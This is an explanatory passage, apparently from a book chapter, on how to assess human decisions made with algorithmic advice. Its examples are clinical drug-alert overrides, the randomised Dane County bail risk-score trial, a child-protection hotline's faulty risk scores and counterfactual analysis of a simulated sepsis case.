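McCoy (2010), in *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury*, studied alerts of this kind at Vanderbilt University Hospital. Kidney specialists read the charts of 300 randomly chosen patients and made two judgments about each of 487 alerts. They first decided whether the alert should have appeared, then whether the doctor's response was acceptable. The totals imply these counts:

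| Alert | Response | What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Appropriate | The doctor dealt properly with a valid warning | 317 |
| Appropriate | Inappropriate | The doctor ignored or mishandled a valid warning | 74 |
| Inappropriate | Appropriate | The doctor responded acceptably to a useless warning | 88 |
| Inappropriate | Inappropriate | The doctor responded wrongly to a useless warning | 8 |

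The software produced 96 inappropriate alerts, and doctors kept 88 of them from affecting treatment. A simple tally of the 82 inappropriate responses would attribute 74 to the doctors and 8 to the software. Most of these responses involved a failure to act on an appropriate alert, although McCoy had expected inappropriate alerts to cause many of them.

The reviewers attributed 10 of the 96 inappropriate alerts to a laboratory error and 16 to a drug that interfered with the creatinine test. In those cases, the rule may have worked correctly on a false result. For 29 alerts, the doctor had already adjusted the dose, which a better rule could have checked. Reviewers could give several reasons for one alert, so these counts overlap.

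The two judgments were also less separate than they appear in the table. An alert counted as inappropriate only if it was irrelevant and changing the patient's care would have been wrong. Yet for 22 of the 96 inappropriate alerts, the reviewers said the doctor should have changed the dose or its timing.

The result also depends on when the doctor's response is recorded. *JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on the published version of the study, says that doctors initially overrode 400 of the 487 alerts (82%) but changed or stopped 228 of the drugs (47%) within 24 hours. An analysis that counts only the first click makes a doctor who defers an alert to consult a pharmacist look careless.

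### The same method at a second hospital

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, applied the method to 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. These alerts appeared beside the order and did not require a reply. The researchers chose them from the 20 drug alerts that doctors overrode most often, so the share of useless alerts is higher than in a random sample.

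| | Vanderbilt | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 487 | 382 |
| Appropriate alerts | 391 (80%) | 28 (7%) |
| All inappropriate responses | 82 (17%) | 23 (6%) |
| Inappropriate responses to appropriate alerts | 74 of 391 (19%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Inappropriate responses to inappropriate alerts | 8 of 96 (8%) | 8 of 354 (2%) |

The Seoul doctors had a lower overall rate of inappropriate responses, 6% against 17%, but most of their alerts were useless, and ignoring a useless alert counts as an appropriate response. They mishandled more than half of the 28 valid alerts, though 28 is too few for a precise estimate. The reviewers could not classify another six responses, partly because the system never prompted doctors for their reasons.

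The Seoul study also found that its log undercounted overrides, the reverse of the problem at Vanderbilt. Doctors often cancelled an order after an alert, then placed the same order again. Park and colleagues counted this as an override if the repeat order came within 48 hours. The log showed 200 overrides and 182 acceptances, but chart review found 355 overrides, so at least 155 of the logged acceptances were overrides.

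### Audits of overridden alerts

Many audits examine only the alerts that doctors overrode. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Of the inappropriate overrides, 34 put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves, and 26 put them at risk of heart damage. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent other clinicians.

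Intensive care patients receive more drugs than other patients and are easier to harm. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston followed 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units. Two pharmacists using written criteria judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They agreed on 92% of cases before discussing the rest.

Patients received the drug after 1,636 of these overrides, and 56 of those cases were followed by a definite or possible injury. The rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones. This is good evidence that the overrides the pharmacists judged inappropriate were riskier, but it does not show that the overrides caused the injuries. Only four of the 56 injuries were definite, and many of the rest were abnormal heart tracings, which the researchers counted because they signal a risk of a dangerous rhythm.

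If both rates refer to the 1,636 cases in which patients received the drug, about three quarters of the injuries followed appropriate overrides. Each appropriate override was less likely to be followed by an injury than an inappropriate one, but there were many more of them. A hospital that treated every injury after an override as a doctor's error would therefore usually be wrong by the pharmacists' standard.

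The most serious case shows how hard it is to assess a single injury. A patient arrived with an abnormal heart tracing and was already taking the HIV drug ritonavir. A doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, while the patient was also on another new drug that can affect heart rhythm. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Heeding the alert would have removed one of several risks, and the reviewers concluded only that the override might have contributed.

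Injuries are too rare for small audits to measure well. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) reviewed a sample from more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. It found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate and identified seven injuries, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no injuries after 43 overrides of warnings against drug combinations. If 7% of such overrides led to injury, a sample of 43 would still have about a 4% chance of containing none.

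The share of appropriate overrides depends heavily on the alerts. In the Boston units, doctors overrode 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined inappropriate. That share is a poor measure of the doctors' judgment because it leaves out the many warnings they accepted. In Seoul, 340 of the 355 overrides (96%) were appropriate. If the hospital removed every useless alert and the doctors behaved as before, only the 15 inappropriate overrides would remain, and the share of appropriate overrides would fall to zero.

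The standard for judging an override inappropriate also varies. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital and assessed the reasons clinicians gave. A doctor may give a poor reason for a correct override, or give a good reason and then not follow it up. For example, "Will monitor", a common reason in the Boston study, justifies an override only if someone then monitors the patient.

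In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, hospital pharmacists used a more practical standard. Doctors had overridden 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Some of the other 96.8% may still have been bad decisions, since a pharmacist may have doubts about a prescription without thinking it worth a call to the doctor.

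### Faults that began before the doctor saw anything

Audits of alerts miss cases where an alert should have appeared but did not. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that recommended thyroid tests for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug, for at least a year. Someone changed the drug's internal code without updating the rule, and the alert stopped appearing for patients who had just started the drug. Someone reading one of those patients' charts would conclude only that the doctor had forgotten the test.

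The researchers collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US healthcare organisations through interviews, surveys and analysis of alert logs:

| Effect | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appeared when it should not | 33 | A pregnancy alert appeared for women of all ages |
| Alert failed to appear | 18 | A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stopped |
| Alert had the wrong text or action | 14 | A sickle-cell alert offered a reply about diabetes |
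| Alert slowed the record system | 3 | A blood-pressure rule searched the records inefficiently |

The most common cause was a mistake in building a correctly designed rule, which accounted for 14 cases. For instance, an alert meant for an inhaled drug also appeared for the nasal spray. In another 11 cases, the design itself was wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine malfunctions involving the way a drug enters the body. These malfunctions caused both false and missing alerts.

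In ten of the 68 cases, staff had introduced a new code or term without updating the rule. At one medical centre, staff added a new brand of carbamazepine, a drug that requires regular blood tests, to the drug list, but the reminder rule still listed only the old brands. Adding the brand was correct, and the rule had been correct when its designers wrote it. The error occurred because no process connected changes in the drug list to the rule, as with the retailer's ambiguous "forecast" label.

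Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, but they are much more likely to notice an unwanted alert than a missing one. When a connection failure stopped one hospital's imaging alerts for four days, nobody complained. Automated monitoring found the problem because the count had fallen from more than 1,000 alerts a day to zero. The 18 missing-alert cases therefore probably understate how common these failures are. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) also found that missing alerts were particularly difficult to detect.

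Overrides can help expose a software fault. Emergency doctors at one hospital kept dismissing a recommendation to give insulin with comments such as "Patient already received insulin". An investigation found that the rule failed to detect some earlier doses. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) also links overrides to malfunctions, which can follow changes in medical advice, hospital policy or software.

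But a high override rate does not prove that a rule is bad. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue* (2026), a set of workshop slides on software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, includes a diagram that labels ignored rules "false positives" and shows the IT team using statistics on these rules to change or remove them. At Vanderbilt, that label would have been wrong for many of the 74 mishandled valid alerts. Checking a sample of charts before removing a rule would reduce the risk of removing a good one.

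Wright, Ai and colleagues argue that healthcare organisations are ultimately responsible for their alerts, including those they buy, and that suppliers should provide tools to monitor them. This division seems sensible because a hospital controls its local codes and can see its alert counts, but many hospitals depend on the supplier to fix defects in the underlying software.

### A valid alert among many useless ones

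Alert fatigue is the tendency to overlook warnings, including important ones, after seeing too many useless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding false alerts can become automatic and lead clinicians to miss true ones. Suppose a doctor correctly dismisses 13 alerts in a row, then dismisses a valid fourteenth. The doctor could have prevented the error by reading the last alert, and the hospital might also have prevented it by removing the first 13.

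Some misses are understandable because checking alerts takes time. If checking an alert against the chart takes 30 seconds, a doctor would spend about 37 seconds to find one valid alert in the Vanderbilt sample and nearly seven minutes in the Seoul sample. Under Lijo's model of checking AI drafts, doctors in Seoul would check less, other things being equal.

Alert fatigue can't explain every mistake. At Vanderbilt, four in five alerts were valid, yet doctors mishandled 19% of the valid ones. At that rate, the Seoul doctors would have mishandled about 5 of their 28 valid alerts instead of 15, and one could attribute the other 10 to the many useless alerts they received. The 10 is only an illustration, because the hospitals differed in their patients, drugs and alert design, and the Vanderbilt doctors had to respond to their alerts.

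Park and colleagues suggest that habitual overriding explains the missed alerts, but call for research on whether the number of alerts changes how doctors respond. A hospital could test this by turning off its least useful alerts for a random half of its doctors, then comparing how both groups respond to the remaining alerts. Wong, Wright and colleagues found that intensive care doctors saw more alerts and overrode a larger share of them after their organisation replaced its own software with a commercial system. This is weaker evidence of fatigue, because doctors may have been right to override more of the new alerts.

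Hospitals can also try to catch misses later, as McCoy did in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt. Every day, a pharmacist used a live display to monitor kidney patients, their drugs and their doctors' responses to alerts. Compared with usual care, this did not significantly speed up changes to prescriptions or reduce injuries. McCoy thought one reason was that the existing alerts and other pharmacists were already preventing many errors. The trial therefore shows only that an extra layer of review added no measurable benefit at Vanderbilt.

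*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a 2022 article on the law of clinical software, distinguishes clinician errors that a system's interface encourages from errors in the system itself. Alert fatigue does not fit neatly into either group. The doctor makes the final mistake, and every rule may work as designed, but rules that ignore a patient's condition can produce hundreds of useless warnings. The doctor has a duty to prescribe safely whether or not an alert appears. It would be reasonable to hold the hospital mainly responsible for a missed warning that its alert design made likely, but to hold the doctor responsible for giving a drug to a patient with a known dangerous allergy to it.

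### Hindsight in chart review

All these judgments depend on people who read the chart later, and they may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. A reviewer who knows that a patient's kidneys failed may see a small rise in creatinine as an obvious warning, but consider the same rise harmless in a patient who recovered.

McCoy told reviewers to judge each alert as of the moment it first appeared, but let them use creatinine results from within 48 hours of the alert to identify laboratory errors and temporary changes. The reviewers cited a temporary change as a reason for 31 of the 96 alerts they judged inappropriate. If the creatinine level returned to normal only after the alert, neither the software nor the doctor had that result when the alert appeared. At the extreme, if all 31 alerts were reasonable when they appeared, the share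 of inappropriate alerts would fall from 20% to 13%.

The main remedy is to hide the outcome, ideally by showing reviewers only what was in the record when the doctor responded. This is technically easy. For the later trial, McCoy wrote a short browser script that hid pharmacists' recommendations from staff reviewing charts, and a similar script could hide every entry made after an alert. Reviewers would then need to assess injuries in a separate stage. In the Boston study, the people who decided whether a drug had injured a patient did not know whether the pharmacists had judged the override appropriate. This kept a bad opinion of the override from influencing the injury count, but it would not stop knowledge of an injury from influencing judgments of the override.

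Choosing cases at random also helps, because a review of injured patients alone leaves out similar decisions that turned out well. A hospital could measure its reviewers' hindsight bias by giving the same charts to two groups and telling only one group what happened to the patients.

Hiding the outcome does not make reviewers agree. The Vanderbilt reviewers agreed on whether an alert was appropriate in 85% of cases, but they would often have agreed by chance because most alerts were appropriate. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

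kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At Vanderbilt, it was 0.46 for the alerts and 0.37 for the responses. In Seoul, it was 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. The Vanderbilt reviewers initially disagreed about 22% of responses, more than the 17% they finally judged inappropriate. They settled these disagreements by consensus, but a different panel might have judged different responses inappropriate.

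Some of the disagreement reflected real differences in medical opinion. Many of the drugs had no accepted standard for prescribing while a patient's kidney function was changing, and some reviewers were more willing than others to wait for another test. McCoy notes that kidney specialists may consider every kidney alert important, while surgeons may find the same alerts a distraction. Charts also often left out why a doctor had chosen a drug or whether the patient had tolerated it before. Asking doctors at the time would fill those gaps, but doctors may take more care over their responses if they know someone is studying them.

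## Judges and child-protection staff who see a risk score

The hospital reviewers could open a patient's chart whether or not the doctor had overridden the alert. A judge's bail decision, however, can remove the evidence needed to assess it. The court usually finds out whether a released defendant commits a new crime before trial, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so unnecessary detentions never show up in the records as errors. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker also determines which cases get a reference answer.

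Offending can be recorded only for people who are released, and these records can mislead. Suppose two judges each see 100 people. One releases 90, of whom 18 offend, and the other releases only the 40 who look safest, of whom 4 offend. The second judge has an offending rate of 10% instead of 20%, but perhaps most of the 60 people this judge detained would not have offended either. Similarly, a retailer cannot observe how a product would have sold in a shop it was removed from. Researchers have dealt with the problem in both settings by randomising part of the process.

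### A trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers believe was the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real criminal hearings. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after each arrest, a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge, chose mainly between a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money before release.

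The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local policies and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived and gave the judge the PSA printout only for even-numbered cases.

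Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from this trial, about 40% of all the cases enrolled. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so counting every match as the judge following the tool would greatly overstate its influence. This comparison serves the same purpose as the first answers in the advice experiments, but only for groups of cases, not individual ones.

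### The judge with and without the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues define an error by what the person would do on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then offends. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. They combine the two in one measure:

classification risk = share of false negatives + c × share of false positives

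Here c is the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. If c is 1, the measure is the share of wrong decisions.

The court can count false negatives but not false positives, so it cannot calculate this risk for either version of the process. It can still estimate the difference between them. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 cases into two equal groups, with these invented results:

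| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 170 | 160 |
| Released and did not offend | 530 | 550 |
| Given bail, behaviour if released unknown | 300 | 290 |

The AI reduced false negatives by 10. False positives are people who would not offend if released but whom the judge gives bail, so their number is everyone who would not offend minus those of them the judge releases. Random assignment makes the total who would not offend about the same in both groups, but nobody knows what it is. If it is 700 in each group, the judge alone wrongly gives bail to 700 − 530 = 170, and the judge with AI to 700 − 550 = 150. If it is 800, the figures are 270 and 250. The difference is 20 either way, because the total cancels out. The AI therefore prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many remain.

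The same calculation works on the real trial. Imai and colleagues give these counts for new crimes, from a slightly earlier version of the data:

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |

False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. The total error rate fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error was about 7 points either way, so the drop could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using the updated data, also found no significant improvement overall or for men, women, white or non-white arrestees.

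This result is good evidence against a very large benefit, but not against a modest one. In the *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a true difference of five points only 30% of the time.

The method also assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's choice between bond and bail. The judge could impose other conditions, such as monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If a high score led the judge to order monitoring along with a signature bond, and the monitoring prevented a crime, the calculation would wrongly count the defendant as someone who would not have offended anyway. The method further assumes that scores from earlier cases do not influence later decisions. A judge who learned from the printouts which facts mattered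 could apply that knowledge in cases without a printout, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

### The score without a judge

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone. The PSA's recommendation is on file for every case, so researchers can compare it with the judge's decision, but some of the outcomes they need are missing.

Take the judge-alone group from the invented example and divide it by what the AI recommended:

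| AI recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | What the court knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 550 | 110 offended, 440 did not |
| Bail | Release | 150 | 60 offended, 90 did not |
| Release | Bail | 100 | Nothing |
| Bail | Bail | 200 | Nothing |

In the 750 cases where the AI and the judge agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases don't affect the difference in their number of errors. In the 150 cases where only the AI wanted bail, it would have avoided 60 of the judge's errors and made 90 new ones, a net increase of 30. In the remaining 100 cases, only the AI would have released the person. It would make 100 more errors than the judge if all of these people would have offended, and 100 fewer if none would have. Replacing the judge with the AI would therefore change the total number of errors by between −70 and +130.

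Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data restrict the answer to a range but don't determine where in the range it lies. More cases of the same kind would not reduce the range to a single value, because they would be missing the same kind of outcomes.

The group in which the judge saw the AI's advice can narrow this range. Suppose the judge there released 580 of the 650 people whom the AI recommended releasing, and 116 of those released offended. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the 650 such people in the judge-alone group should include at least 116 offenders and 464 non-offenders. The court has seen 110 offenders and 440 non-offenders there, so at least 6 of the 100 hidden people would have offended and at least 24 would not. The range shrinks to between 58 fewer errors and 82 more. That still includes zero, so the court could not tell whether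 the AI or the judge was better.

In Dane County, the judge working alone set cash bail in 89 of the 943 cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond. If both kinds of error count equally, the simple range is 178 cases wide, or about 19 percentage points, before the other group narrows it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied the method to Pennsylvania sentencing data, comparing judges' prison decisions with a risk tool the judges had not seen. In 27% of the sample, judges had imprisoned someone the tool predicted would not be re-arrested, so the range was about 54 points wide, too wide to show whether the judges or the tool did better.

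The Dane County range was narrow enough to conclude that the PSA alone would have produced a substantially higher share of false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied c from 0.01 to 100 to see when the evidence favoured the judge or the PSA. It favoured the judge when they treated an unnecessary bail order as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The evidence was ambiguous at lower values and never favoured the PSA.

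Some of the PSA's poor result comes from the threshold that its designers and the county set for bail. In cases where the judge had not seen the PSA, it recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. A system that recommends bail more often tends to make more false positives, even if it ranks people by risk just as well. The second formula uses local policy to turn the scores into recommendations, so a county could make it more lenient without changing the scores. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against this recommendation rule than against the risk scores.

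The evidence favoured a third option, giving everyone a signature bond, over the judge's decisions when a false positive is considered at least roughly twice as bad as a false negative. So for most of the relative weights at which the judge clearly beats the PSA, the court would do better still by abolishing cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked the language model Llama 3 to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It too would have set unnecessary bail far more often than the judge. The method can therefore assess a system that nobody used in the trial. But Llama 3 is much weaker than current models, so its decisions are weak evidence of what they would do.

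The best simple rule was to show judges the PSA only when its scores for missed court dates and new crimes were relatively high and the violence flag was on. This rule would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### Whether bail would have prevented the crime

Someone who offends after a signature bond counts as a false negative even if cash bail would not have stopped them. Some people pay cash bail and leave jail. When the judge set cash bail without seeing the PSA, 53 of the 238 people had a new crime on record. If a person would have offended under either decision, the judge misjudged their risk but did not cause the crime by releasing them.

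Imai and colleagues had tried to separate these cases in their earlier analysis of the trial. They sorted people by what each would do under both decisions:

| Type of case | Offends on signature bond | Offends on cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Risky | Yes | Yes |

These groups are called principal strata. They match causal contribution better than false negatives do, because the choice between bond and bail changes the outcome only in preventable cases. A helpful score would make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. Whether it should make the judge stricter in risky cases depends on the harm and expense of detention.

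Nobody can observe one person under both decisions, so this approach needs more assumptions than the later one. Both approaches assume random assignment and that the score affects behaviour only through the judge's decision. Imai and colleagues also assume monotonicity, meaning that cash bail never causes someone to offend who would not have offended on a signature bond. This assumption could fail if raising the money leaves someone in financial difficulty and they turn to crime.

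With these assumptions, the researchers can tell whether the score made the judge stricter or more lenient in each type of case, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the effect, Imai and colleagues also assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same access to the PSA, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave. This is hard to believe, because the judge also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, none of which was in the data. If the judge released people with steady jobs, and those people were less likely to offend, the estimates would be wrong. The researchers tested moderate violations of this assumption and got broadly similar results, although those for women became very uncertain.

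For missed court dates, an estimated 67% of cases were safe, 6% were preventable with bail of up to $1,000, 7% were preventable only with higher bail, and 20% were risky. If the court released everyone, 33% would miss a court date, but about three fifths of those would miss it even with high bail. The later method would count all 33% as errors.

The PSA had little overall effect on decisions in any of these groups. The researchers found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards higher-risk men, but the data included only 400 women.

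The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases and makes the question of prevention more important. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations when they had the PSA. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond with the PSA, compared with 58% without it. But 28% of people committed a new crime when the PSA was available and 27% when it was not, an insignificant difference. The PSA also had no measurable effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

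Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. People with very different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well. Bail also seemed to deter very little. They estimated that only about 5% of arrestees would change their behaviour because of the bail decision, which is lower than the earlier estimates for missed court dates suggest. If the 5% is right, even a perfect score used by a perfect judge could not prevent many crimes or missed court dates through bail. Better scores could still spare people unnecessary bail.

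### Judges who beat the algorithm

The Dane County results are averages over all decisions, but judges differ. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions in a US city, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

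Their study is one of a group that compare judges who receive similar cases more or less by chance. It did not randomise access to a score. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 people and 9 offend, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar people and 21 offend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge does, then 12 of the extra 30 people offended, or 40%. This estimates how often those 30 people would have offended if the strict judge had released them. The estimate is wrong if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, since the lenient judge might then detain some people whom the strict one would release. The method for the Dane County trial does not assume that judges agree in this way.

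The two studies' results do not necessarily contradict each other, even though the judge did at least as well as the tool in Dane County and most judges did worse than the algorithm in the other city. The studies used different tools and courts, and they measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat unnecessary bail as an error, which counts against a tool that often recommends bail. Angelova and colleagues look at misconduct among released defendants and focus on overrides, so the many decisions on which judge and algorithm agree have less effect on their result. Neither study shows whether judges or algorithms are better in general.

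Because judges differ, assigning each one the average judge's share of the error would understate the share of most judges and overstate that of the best tenth. A court could let only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would need a long record for each judge to tell skill from luck, as a company does for each of its demand planners.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial barely changed. In Kentucky, where some bail cases came with a recommendation and others did not, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%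 in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they follow a recommendation. If so, an algorithm can change decisions without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Staff who screen calls about possible child abuse face the selective labels problem in reverse. The agency learns more about a family when a screener sends the call for investigation, but if the screener closes it, the agency may never find out that a child was in danger. The hidden errors are therefore failures to act, whereas in bail decisions they are unnecessary restrictions.

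*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who saw a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some calls. The researchers knew what the score should have been, so they could check whether screeners treated wrong scores differently from correct ones.

Suppose two calls both show a low score, but one should have shown a high score. A screener who relied only on the displayed score would treat them alike. If screeners more often investigate the calls that should have shown a high score, they must be using other information, such as what the caller said or the family's earlier contact with the agency. This comparison needs only the displayed score, the correct score and the screener's decision, so it works even for calls that nobody investigated and avoids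 the selective labels problem.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had some ability to resist the software's errors while working on real families' cases, and without knowing that anyone would later study those errors. The hotel-review experiment had none of these features, and its participants could barely tell right advice from wrong without highlights.

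However, the correct score was only what the software would have displayed without the fault, and it could still predict danger to the child poorly. The study shows that screeners resisted a malfunction, but not that they could spot the model's mistakes when it was working properly. Those mistakes may be harder to spot because the score would fit the family's records. Screeners who followed a wrong score may also have had no information that contradicted it, in which case they were not responsible for missing the error.

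The screeners' decisions also appeared to improve after the county introduced the tool. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, a larger share of the families whom screeners referred for investigation later received services. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of wrong and correct scores, because a screener can raise that share by referring only the clearest cases, and the figure would not include the children missed as a result. Other changes at the agency could also have affected who received services. To find some of the missed children, the county could investigate a small random sample of the calls that screeners would otherwise close. This would supply some of the missing reference answers, but it would intrude on families who may have done nothing wrong.

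## A clinician and an AI treating a simulated sepsis patient

The Dane County trial could estimate how many arrestees a different bail rule would have handled correctly, but not what a particular defendant would have done. After a bad outcome, people usually want an answer about that one case. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that a patient suing for malpractice must show that they would have escaped injury "but for" the doctor's substandard care. Nobody can go back and treat the patient differently, so researchers build a model of the case and replay it. One group has done this for a clinician and an AI treating the same simulated patient over many hours.

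### Replaying one case

A structural causal model describes a process using one equation for each variable. Each equation calculates its variable from the earlier variables that affect it and from a hidden quantity called noise, which represents everything the model leaves out. All the chance in the process comes from the noise, so if we knew its values, we could calculate exactly what happens.

Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps:

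1. Infer from what happened which values the noise could have had.
2. Change one action and leave the other equations alone.
3. Run the equations again with the inferred noise.

Suppose 60% of patients survive with treatment A and 80% with treatment B. The model gives each patient a hidden frailty score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Patients survive treatment A if their score is below 0.6, and treatment B if it is below 0.8. One patient received A and died, so this patient's score was between 0.6 and 1. Treatment B would have saved the patient if the score was in the lower half of that range, below 0.8, and the chance of that is 50%.

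The 50% is lower than the 80% because the death is evidence that this patient was hard to save. A doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient needs the 80% figure, and someone investigating this death needs the 50% figure.

### The patient, the clinician and the AI

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts a simulator of sepsis treatment, used earlier by Oberst and Sontag, for two decision-makers. The simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and a 20% chance of diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of the eight possible combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it with another combination. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives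 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

The clinician is also software, so the results illustrate how the method works but do not show how real doctors behave. The researchers trained the clinician on the simulator's true probabilities and the AI on probabilities that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors. They also set a trust level that determined how often the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations.

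*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines one simulated patient whose treatment failed. At step 10, the AI recommended antibiotics and ventilation, and the clinician followed the recommendation. The researchers estimated that the treatment would have had an 82% probability of success if the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics and vasopressors. The AI's mistake is consistent with the flaw in its training, which led it to undervalue vasopressors.

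The 82% may be the chance that the patient would have survived the step at which they actually died, not the chance of full recovery. *Agent-Specific Effects* calculates the first of these, and the later paper closely follows its set-up. A patient who survived that step could still die at a later one.

### Two routes from the override to the outcome

An override at step 10 changes the patient's condition at step 11. This can change the AI's next recommendation and the clinician's response to it, which can change the patient's condition again. Much of the benefit of one good decision may therefore come through later decisions. A different recommendation from the AI could have a large effect only because it prompted the clinician to act differently, not because the recommended treatment was better.

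To separate these routes, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare what happened with two replays:

| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later treatments | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Ventilation | As actually given | 0 |
| Mixed replay | Ventilation | As they would have been after the override | 0.374 |
| Override replay | Vasopressors | As they would have been after the override | 0.820 |

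The total counterfactual effect is 0.820, the difference in outcome between the override replay and what happened. The total agent-specific effect is 0.374, the difference in outcome between the mixed replay and what happened. It measures how much the outcome would improve if the clinician and the AI made the later decisions they would have made after the override, but the patient still received the original treatment at step 10.

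The reverse state-specific effect starts from the override replay. It measures how much the outcome would change if the override no longer affected the patient directly, but the later decisions stayed as they were in that replay. Here it is 0.374 − 0.820 = −0.446. The researchers' decomposition theorem is:

total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

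0.820 = 0.374 − (−0.446)

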